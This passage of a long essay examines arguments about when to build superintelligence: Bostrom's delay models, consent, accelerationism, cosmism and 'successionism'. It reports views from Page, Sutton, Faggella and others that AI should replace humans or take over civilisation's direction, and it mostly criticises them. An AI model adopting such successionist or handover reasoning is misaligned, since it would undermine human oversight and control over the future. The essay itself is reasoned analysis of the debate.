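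In Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", the dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom argues that people are too used to ageing to see it as an emergency. He estimated that it kills about 70 people a minute, so finding a cure in 24 years instead of 25 would save more people than live in Canada.

The king in the fable faces a decision about timing, though the fable contains no AI. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells him that the missile is ready. Firing it at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back four years, and he orders another week of checks. The dragon would kill about 146 million people in four more years, so the checks are worth the wait if they cut the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point. The king could build another missile after a miss, but nobody could try again after an AI had killed everyone.

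### What a year of delay costs

The same calculation works for real deaths. According to UN figures published by Our World in Data, 63 million people died in 2025, and Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) gives a world population of 8.2 billion. That means 0.77 per cent of people died that year, which matches the death rate of 7.67 per thousand listed by Statistics Times.

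If superintelligence would either kill everyone or immediately end death, 63 million people would die during a one-year delay. The delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.77 percentage points.

This test is much stricter than the one in the astronomical waste argument, where a one-year delay was worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one chance in a billion. Leaving out future people makes the threshold nearly eight million times higher.

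The threshold falls if the cure would save fewer people:

| What superintelligence would do if it went well | Lives lost by a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| End death for everyone | 63 million | 0.77 points |
| Have a 50% chance of ending death for everyone | 31.5 million | 0.38 points |
| End death for a fifth of people | 12.6 million | 0.15 points |
| Have a 50% chance of ending death for a fifth of people | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |

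Even if doctors need twenty years to turn the AI's discoveries into treatments, building the AI a year later still delays the cure by a year, and another year's worth of people die. This lag lowers the threshold only if something else might produce the cure in the meantime. For instance, if ordinary medicine has an even chance of finding the cure first, the threshold drops by half.

The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay also falls as AI becomes more dangerous. If the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, anyone who dies during the delay would have had a 50 per cent chance of dying in the catastrophe anyway, so the delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points.

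### Bostrom's model

Bostrom (2026) analyzed this trade-off in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His 2003 paper had counted future people, but here he took a person-affecting view and considered only people who already exist. He was partly responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and wrote that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

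His simplest version offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

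which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

In the next version people can wait while researchers make AI safer, and the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. These are some of the delays that maximise life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
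| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is high and AI safety improves at a moderate pace. People have little reason to wait if safety improves slowly, and they don't need to wait long if it improves very fast.

The best delay depends on what people value. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, it is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people care 3 per cent less about each successive year. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should launch at once. If each extra year is worth slightly less to someone who already has many, the best delay is 1.1 years.

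An unreliable cure also looks better when we count years of life rather than lives. Suppose the cure has a 10 per cent chance of working. The average person would then lose 176 expected years to extinction, 140 of them from the possible cure. Someone who dies during the delay loses the same 140. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay would still have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.08 if every death counts equally.

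A more serious problem is that Bostrom's death rate is too high. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies each year. The real figure is less than a third of that, because most deaths come in old age and most people are not old. In the example of a 20 per cent risk, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by two points, and each later year lowers it by less. At Bostrom's death rate, waiting is worthwhile only while it lowers the risk by about two points a year, which it stops doing within months. At the real rate, 0.6 points a year is enough. Putting the real rate into his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less once we allow for today's population growing older.

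Bostrom's fuller models separate the time needed to develop the system from any pause before its release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on somebody being able to pause then, and Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only months apart. He also warns that a badly run pause could push research into less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban.

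### What the replies said

Bostrom wrote that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. But Jack Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, gave the paper the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026). At least one person with influence over the pace of AI therefore took the paper as encouragement.

Many readers on LessWrong objected to the premises. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another commenter said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it worth working out as one part of a more complicated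 ethics. He added that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones.

That is a fair defence of studying the view, but the results change a lot when people give future generations even a little weight. One reader rebuilt the model and assumed people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the example where the best delay had been eight months, it rose to eleven years, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

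The same reader noticed that the simplest model treats a plan with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as equal to a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest very long lives. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, yet the first is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because the second leaves survivors. (Parfit made the same point by comparing two nuclear wars.) Bostrom replied that the model shows only the effect on life expectancy, and that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. Both points are reasonable, and both mean that a longer life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

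Another objection is that ageing might be treated without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such a treatment would make waiting much less harmful. If people knew that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they might sensibly wait fifty years for safer AI, because they would be less likely to die in that time than they are to die in ten years now. But he never estimates how likely such a treatment is. When commenters raised this possibility and cryonics, he said that longevity research had so far been slow and that very few people choose to be frozen.

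### Would a longer life be better?

All of these calculations assume that living longer is good. In the fable, the king's adviser on morality calls life's shortness a blessing and says that wanting to kill the dragon distracts people from living well. Bostrom took most of the adviser's phrases from real opponents of life extension and cites the bioethicist Leon Kass. He answers them through a small boy, who interrupts the meeting to say he wants his grandmother back.

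The boy's case is a good reply to anyone who thinks that death does no harm. It is less useful against the worry that rulers and owners who never died would never make room for anyone else. The worry that people would tire of life is weaker, since a cure for ageing would not force anyone to go on living.

In the 2026 paper Bostrom considers a milder objection, that a life is like a cup and is full at about seventy. He agrees that it would then be best to delay superintelligence significantly longer, because the old would have little to gain from it and the young a great deal to lose. He rejects the idea because people may be confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence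 that life is still valuable after seventy, but we can infer little from it about whether the nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as the thirtieth.

### Who agreed to the gamble?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI companies owe people something like the consent a surgeon seeks before operating. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who at least asks the passengers whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing them.

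Häggström admits that individual consent cannot work, because giving each person a veto would block almost every large project. He calls instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters. He also warns against judging each new model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI. If companies took that risk with every release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

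In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom's timing paper never mentions consent. Bostrom told his LessWrong critics that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. But the omission matters because he compares the launch to surgery, and this operation, if it failed, would also kill people who had refused it. A dying woman could accept the odds for herself, but not for her grandchildren, and Bostrom acknowledges that she might prefer a later launch for their sake.

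Supporters of building AI faster can reply that the dying have not consented to waiting either. This is true, and it is a real objection to any pause. But waiting leaves the dying with an illness they already have, while a launch exposes everyone to a danger that somebody chose to create. A vote would not remove this conflict, since the old and the sick have more reason than the young to accept a high risk.

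The people who decide whether to deploy AGI may also want to escape death themselves. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should take larger risks than is best for humanity, because they give weight to their own deaths in a catastrophe but not to the loss of future generations.

### Amodei and Yudkowsky

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has personal reasons to want AI developed quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Curing those diseases would still fall well short of Bostrom's 1,400 years, because people would continue to age. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts AI's great potential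 more than he argues for it.

Amodei nonetheless concluded in September 2026 that companies must slow down. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. His point usefully corrects Bostrom's basic model, in which the risk falls at a steady rate as time passes, because a delay helps only if people use it well.

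These measures would cause tiny delays compared with those in Bostrom's table. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland and colleagues estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If it postponed a guaranteed cure for death by the same amount, roughly 430,000 more people would die, and the delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in 19,000. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years and an international agreement. To be justified, a ten-year slowdown would have to cut the risk by about eight percentage points, which is plausible for someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent or more.

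Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Häggström had compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. After the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that Amodei was offering to slow to 85.

Yudkowsky also wants people to stop dying, yet he calls for a halt to superintelligence. These positions are consistent if AI is nearly certain to kill everyone. If the risk is 99 per cent, hardly anyone who died during a one-year delay would otherwise have lived to receive the cure, so cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be more than enough to justify the delay. Even in Bostrom's model, the best delay at that level of risk is 35 years if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, and superintelligence should never be launched if the risk never falls. In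 these calculations, Yudkowsky and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous superintelligence is. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want someone to build it eventually, after genetically enhanced researchers have learned how to do so safely.

### The grandmother

At the end of the fable, the boy who wanted his grandmother back, now a grown man, tells the king that as a child he did not understand he was asking for the impossible. The king has the bells rung for the dead, and the survivors go on living without them.

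Fedorov would have thought the boy was right the first time, and would have condemned Bostrom's 2026 model because its goal is long life only for the living. Bostrom remarks in the paper that most people are already dead, but he gives them no weight in his tables.

If Fedorov was right that science could resurrect everyone who has died, the argument for haste almost disappears. People who died during a delay would return with everyone else, so they would lose only time. Extinction would leave nobody to bring back the dead, so every earlier generation would stay dead too. A few of Bostrom's commenters similarly noted that an AI able to reconstruct the dead would change the calculation. But people who delayed AI for this reason would be risking real deaths now on a technology that may never exist.

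No document connects Fedorov to the fable or to the timing paper. Bostrom's notes to the fable cite gerontologists and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, but no cosmist. Fedorov and Bostrom both treated death as a problem for science to solve, but on present evidence they reached this view independently. Bostrom's argument does not include Fedorov's distinctive idea of a duty to people who have already died.

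## What do accelerationists and self-described cosmists want from AI?

Hugo de Garis, Ben Goertzel and Giulio Prisco, who all wrote about AI, called their views cosmist, which Bostrom never did. Their small English-language current, modern cosmism, dates mainly from the 2000s. It shares its name with Russian cosmism, but the three men differed greatly in how much they took from it.

### De Garis and the artilect war

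Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, feared where his research might lead. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) predicted that brain-like computers would create the main political issue of the next century. He used "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine of godlike intelligence. He later divided humanity into "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who would want to stop them. The extropians knew of this division by August 1997, when Finney (1997) told their mailing list about de Garis's interview with *Wired* in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*.

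De Garis based the word "godlike" on a calculation. He estimated that a human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, while a hand-held computer that stored one bit on every atom might process 10⁴⁰, and one the size of an asteroid 10⁵². He expected engineers to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but they did not. He also accepted that speed alone might not make a machine intelligent, and relied on neuroscience to supply whatever else was needed.

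In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) wrote that Cosmists would regard a world without artilects as a "cosmic tragedy", because it would freeze evolution at the human level. Terrans would reply that artilects might care as little about people as people do about mosquitoes, and that the only way to avoid this risk is not to build them. He also described "Cyborgs", who want to become artilects by adding to their own brains, much as the extropians hoped to merge with their machines. He expected the Terrans to treat Cyborgs as enemies too.

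In a later conference paper with the same title, de Garis explained why he expected a war. He argued that Terrans would have to strike before artilects existed, because afterwards they would lose, and that Cosmists could follow the same reasoning and would arm themselves in advance. He predicted billions of deaths by extending a graph of death tolls in major wars, which rise from one million in the Napoleonic Wars to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War.

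The graph is poor evidence because three wars are too few to show a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people. His point about timing is better, but it depends on opponents of AI being willing to kill millions. Yudkowsky and others who want to stop superintelligence have instead asked governments for a halt, although enforcing one could still lead to war if a powerful country refused.

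De Garis, who wanted to build artilects but was terrified of what they might do, said he felt "schizophrenic" about the question. When he asked his audiences whether humanity should build them despite the risk of extinction, neither side usually got more than 60 per cent of the vote.

He derived "Cosmist" from the word "cosmos", and his conference paper doesn't mention the Russians. He seems to have arrived at their name independently.

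### Goertzel, Prisco and the Russians

Goertzel (2010) knew that other people had used the word "cosmism" when he wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. He defined it as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe, and chose the name "for lack of a better one" because he thought "transhumanism" put too much emphasis on humanity. His two-page history of the term quotes Wikipedia on Tsiolkovsky and de Garis and leaves out Fedorov. It also dates the Russian cosmists too early, to the mid-1800s, when Tsiolkovsky was at most a small child.

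Goertzel traced the book's main theme to the science fiction and Asian history he read between the ages of six and nine. His first principle is that everything has some form of awareness. Tsiolkovsky had believed the same of atoms, but Goertzel quoted the American philosopher Charles Peirce in support.

Goertzel also had a personal link to Soviet thought through Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American computer scientist he had worked with in the late 1990s (not Alexey Turchin, who writes about resurrection). He dedicated the book to Turchin and wrote that he had rarely met anyone "more Cosmist" in attitude, though they never explicitly discussed cosmism. Goertzel therefore knowingly reused the Russian cosmists' name, but most of his doctrine came from elsewhere.

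The book opens with ten convictions that Prisco had drafted for a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which Goertzel edited and extended. According to these convictions, people will merge with technology, upload their minds, spread to the stars and eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". In a note to the list, Prisco explained that "will" expressed an intention, not inevitability.

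Prisco gave the Russians a much larger role than Goertzel did. In *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism* (2015), he accepted George Carey's account that Fedorov helped inspire the Russian space programme, though Siddiqi had found very little evidence of such an influence. He also wrote that technological resurrection is central to both Russian and modern cosmism. It was central for Fedorov, but Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky had no such plan. Prisco was drawn to resurrection by the hope of seeing loved ones again, whereas Fedorov thought the living owed it to the dead. Prisco clearly drew directly on Fedorov, but he did not adopt the idea of a debt.

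Goertzel devoted a chapter to whether cosmism advocates human extinction. An anthropologist's essay for CASTAC, *Transhumanism, Tragic Humanism, and The View From Nowhere*, suggests that it does, attributing to Goertzel and Bostrom the view that humans make way for higher forms of intelligence. Goertzel's own answer was more qualified. His three basic values were joy, growth and choice, and he thought that abolishing people by force would violate choice. If forced to choose, though, he would take a joyful, free world without humans over a static fascist world of humans. He considered such a choice very unlikely, and advised people to look for a technology or a way of thinking that would make it unnecessary.

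He also admitted that he could not guarantee human welfare after superintelligence, but he still favoured building it quickly because many separate groups were already developing dangerous technologies, often for military use. He wrote that a different approach would almost surely make sense if a benevolent committee governed the world's technology. His argument for speed would therefore be much weaker if governments could agree to coordinate.

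### The physics of effective accelerationism

Prisco had treated the future as something people choose, but the founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, claimed that physics was already pushing towards it. Its supporters want AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos introduced the movement in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

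*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) bases its reasoning on "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that when energy flows through matter, the matter may rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of the energy and release it as heat. Jezos and bayeslord treated life as one result of this process and intelligence as a faster version of it. They also described capitalism as a form of intelligence, because companies compete for resources and the useful ones grow. The forum post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* summarises the idea as a simple law of physics that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life, including "super-organisms" such as countries and markets.

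England's hypothesis builds on a result about how hard it is to undo a change. In its simplest form, for a small system in surroundings at temperature *T*, the result is

probability of the change / probability of its exact reverse = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

where *Q* is the heat the change releases and *k* is a constant of nature. If *Q* is 20 times *kT*, the change is nearly 500 million times likelier than its reverse. Matter that has released a lot of heat while taking on a new form will therefore seldom go back to the old one.

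Jezos and bayeslord went much further, concluding that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. But the formula only compares a change with its own reversal. It doesn't rank possible futures, because it leaves out how fast each change can begin. Burning paper releases plenty of heat, and the ash never turns back into paper, yet a sheet can lie in a drawer for centuries without catching fire. Releasing heat is also a poor sign of intelligence, since a forest fire releases energy far faster than the living forest does.

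Even if a prediction is correct, it does not follow that people should help it come true. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the two founders go from describing what physics favours to saying that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor tells her that the universe wills her death so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things, then spends the rest of the visit describing the nitrogen cycle. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but the woman still has good reason to want treatment.

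The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no statement about what is the case implies, by itself, what anyone ought to do. An accelerationist can fill this gap by adding the premise that more intelligence is good. That is a respectable view, but the moral argument then depends on it, and thermodynamics cannot justify it. Physics also does not explain why the process needs a movement to help it. If people can slow the process down, they have a choice about whether to do so.

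Jezos and bayeslord also argued against regulation by citing the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They inferred that societies adapt best when many people try many things, and that regulators, who see only part of a complicated system, tend to suppress this variety. This is good advice for restaurants or software, where failures are small and others can learn from them. But selection works by removing failures, so it cannot improve anything if one of them kills everyone.

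### Measuring progress in watts

Accelerationists often describe the growth they want as climbing the Kardashev scale. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types by how much power they use. Type I was close to the level of humanity at the time, Type II commands the whole output of a star, and Type III commands that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later moved Type I up to 10¹⁶ watts and filled in the steps between the types with a formula,

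*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10

where *P* is power in watts. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, or 2 × 10¹³, counting fuel as well as electricity. The logarithm of that number is about 13.3, so *K* is (13.3 − 6)/10, or 0.73. Doubling the world's energy use would raise *K* by only 0.03.

The last column of the next table shows how long humanity would take to reach each level if its energy use grew by 2 per cent a year.

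| Level | Power in watts | *K* | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | – |
| Sagan's Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 310 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 460 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 1,540 |

Tsiolkovsky's estimate that the solar system could support two billion times the Earth's energy corresponds to the bottom row, and he published it 35 years before Kardashev's paper. The accelerationists took their measure from Kardashev, a Soviet astronomer, and nothing in their founding post suggests that they knew of Tsiolkovsky's estimate.

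The scale is useful for astronomers looking for distant civilisations, because a telescope might detect their power use. It works badly as a goal. A society that learned to live equally well on half the energy would move down the scale, and a prison that covered a planet could score higher than a happy town. Machines that had replaced everyone would score the same as people using the same amount of power. The scale also ignores side effects. If people generated 10¹⁶ watts by nuclear fusion on the Earth's surface, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly five degrees or more.

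### Land, the extropians and Andreessen

In their post, Jezos and bayeslord credited the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Mother Jones names Land first among the forerunners of e/acc and places him in a research group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land had written of a "technocapital singularity", in which markets and machines drive each other's growth until they escape human control. Jezos and bayeslord used the same phrase for the end point they hoped to reach. They were more optimistic than Land, who did not expect the process to do people any good.

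The link to the extropians is looser. Verdon's company, which designs chips that use random electrical noise for AI calculations, is called Extropic, after the word that Morrow coined in the 1980s. The founding post doesn't mention Morrow or Max More. Its trust in markets closely resembles their idea of spontaneous order, but that idea is also found in many other places. The post also distinguishes e/acc from transhumanism because e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Max More would have thought this a strange contrast, since he had no objection to leaving biology behind, though he expected the people he knew to make that change too.

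In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which brought these ideas to a much larger audience. He listed Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Land and Hayek among the movement's "patron saints", and credited Land with the term "techno-capital machine". He argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. Bostrom later quantified the same concern, but often found some delay worthwhile.

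Andreessen also changed the purpose of acceleration. He insisted that the machines work for people, while Jezos had called himself a post-humanist and wanted consciousness to move to "non-biological substrates" so that it could reach the stars. People with either goal can support fast AI development, and they will agree until a machine's interests conflict with human ones.

The movement's political allies grew stronger after 2023. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict regulation of AI. But by late 2026, the people building AI had become harder to win over to accelerationism. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) found that many people in San Francisco expected AI systems to start improving themselves within months, which is roughly what the accelerationists had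 hoped for. Yet it reported "little optimism" among those who seemed to know most. That November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed ways to restrain AI development.

### Who welcomes a successor?

By then the dispute had moved on to succession, the replacement of humanity by machine minds as the leading form of intelligence. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold AI down or align it with human values, even if people go extinct as a result. Teslo believes that few people hold this view, though some who do are prominent.

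Larry Page is the best known of them, but his views are known from other people's reports. These include accounts of his quarrel with Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). According to Tegmark, Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people set digital minds free rather than trying to enslave them. This condition doesn't require the machines to treat people well.

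Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, has publicly defended succession from humans to AI. In a 2023 talk, he quoted Hans Moravec's advice to give intelligent machines every advantage and to "bow out" once people can no longer contribute. Sutton's view of succession therefore drew at least partly on one of the extropians' favourite authors, who had written for *Extropy*.

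In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. He said that no single authority governs humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He thought humanity could be proud of having started a new stage in the history of the universe, in which minds design other minds.

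The first step is doubtful as a prediction, because countries without a common government have still agreed to limit some weapons. The last step is also doubtful, because intelligence is only one source of power, and the most intelligent people seldom run their countries. If Sutton is right about all four steps, succession will happen, but being proud of it is a separate judgement, and someone could accept every step and be horrified. Sutton told Patel that he would like the change to be voluntary.

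Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes that Faggella calls what he wants to pass on "potentia" and believes people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

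Faggella's test of consciousness addresses the worst possibility, that machines fill the universe and none of them feels anything. The founders of e/acc had dismissed this danger, claiming without evidence that evolution would put unconscious "zombie" minds at a disadvantage. But a machine might well compete for resources without experiencing anything. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, so Faggella's condition is a reason to delay a handover that he wants in principle.

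### Musk's boot loader

Musk feared succession by AI at first but has gradually become more relaxed about it. In August 2014, he tweeted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main system and then has nothing more to do. In April 2025, Musk repeated that humanity increasingly appeared to be one, but this time he didn't say he hoped otherwise. Ginevra Davis compares the two tweets in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* and reads the second as coming from someone who has given up on a future led by humans.

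Both tweets are predictions, which Musk could make without wanting them to come true. But Teslo quotes a later remark in which Musk called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". This shows that he approves of at least one way it might happen. It also makes it more plausible that the "light of consciousness" in SpaceX's mission need not be human.

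Davis finds something to admire in the role of boot loader and compares it to that of immigrants who gave up a great deal for their children. But Davis leaves out that the immigrants wanted a better life for children they loved, and that most of them expected to see some of it. A superintelligence might have no interest in the people who made it.

### Who rejects succession?

Sam Altman used Musk's image of humans as the boot loader for digital intelligence in a 2017 essay, "The Merge". He thought people could either play that role and fade away or find a successful way to merge with digital intelligence. He preferred merging, which made him a Cyborg in de Garis's terms.

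In November 2026, Altman emphasized human control of AI. He and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", though they differed over the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). On 30 November they published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they treated human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improved and as "human capabilities grow", in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

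The proposal rejects succession but not superintelligence, and its limits leave room for people to keep up by enhancing themselves. A company racing others has a motive to find its own safety measures convincing, so the proposal would mean little unless someone outside the companies could refuse to raise the limits.

Humanity could lose control to AI without going extinct. Teslo describes a more popular idea called handover, in which people live in comfort while a benevolent AI decides civilisation's direction. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Amodei rejected the idea in late November, but Williams thinks that Amodei's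 earlier writing implies it and that other Anthropic leaders have endorsed it more openly.

People may therefore reject succession while still expecting humans to lose their leading place. Torres similarly argues that people who hope to upload their minds object to machines that would replace them, but that many would be content for posthumans to take over from biological people if the posthumans were transformed versions of themselves. That difference matters much less to people who cannot afford the procedure or don't want it than to those who are transformed.

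### Tsiolkovsky and Fedorov on succession

Tsiolkovsky would have sided with the successionists, since he expected better beings to replace humanity and thought this would be a kindness. The founders of e/acc, Jezos and bayeslord, judged what counts as better by energy and intelligence, whereas Tsiolkovsky wanted to abolish suffering and would have asked first whether the machines were happy. He also wanted a single wise ruler to direct the change, which Jezos and bayeslord would have condemned as top-down control.

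Tsiolkovsky's belief that atoms can feel would have solved two of the successionists' problems. If all matter can feel, a machine civilisation would feel something, although he thought that how much a thing feels depends on how it is organised. People would also have a personal stake in their successors, because their own atoms would one day be part of them. Sutton and Page lack that doctrine, so they have to persuade people to care about a future that those people and their descendants may never share. No document connects either man, or the founders of e/acc, to Tsiolkovsky, and Darwin is again the more likely shared source.

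Fedorov would have seen AI replacing humanity as the very wrong his whole philosophy opposed. Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and said that we, as their parents, should make way for them. Fedorov had condemned progress in almost the same terms, as sons pushing their fathers aside. He would have objected even to a kind, conscious and brilliant successor, unless it worked to resurrect the people it had replaced.

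Fedorov would have agreed with Altman and Brockman that people must not give way to machines. But Altman and Brockman want to protect the freedom of the living to choose their own future, while Fedorov thought the living had a duty to fulfil before they were free to choose. Among people who now call themselves cosmists, Prisco comes closest to Fedorov, since he wants to use advanced technology to bring back everyone who has ever lived.

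## Are the critics right to trace AI ambitions to eugenics and religion?

The C in TESCREAL stands for Goertzel's cosmism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym for seven overlapping ideologies. In 2024 they argued in the journal *First Monday* that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task. They traced this ambition to the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They and other critics also compare the ambition to build AGI to a religion.

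### The seven ideologies

The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion, Torres explains how much they had to say to introduce Bostrom. He was a transhumanist who had joined the extropians, expected the Singularity and was a close colleague of Goertzel's. He also had ties to the rationalists and effective altruists and had helped found longtermism. Other people in the paper needed similar introductions.

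The dates in the next table come from an online guide to the paper by Globaia.

| Ideology | Central idea | Began |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome biological limits | Word 1957, movement late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and life should expand without limit, guided by free markets | 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving machines will transform the world | Word 1991 |
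| Cosmism | Posthumans should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Late 2010s |

Cosmism is dated to Goertzel's manifesto. Torres told the Truthdig audience that cosmism goes back to the Russians but that the paper was about the modern form. Torres gives the Russians a larger part in a later encyclopedia article, *TESCREAL*, writing that the whole movement has roots in twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian cosmism.

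There is little evidence that AI ambitions have Russian origins. Max More could not at first recall Fedorov's name, and Goertzel left Fedorov out of his history of cosmism. Fedorov would also be a strange source for a movement descended from eugenics, because he wanted to bring back every ancestor of every people. Tsiolkovsky's wish to eliminate "lowest races" fits the critics' theory much better, but no document shows that a Western transhumanist took the idea from him.

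### From eugenics to AGI

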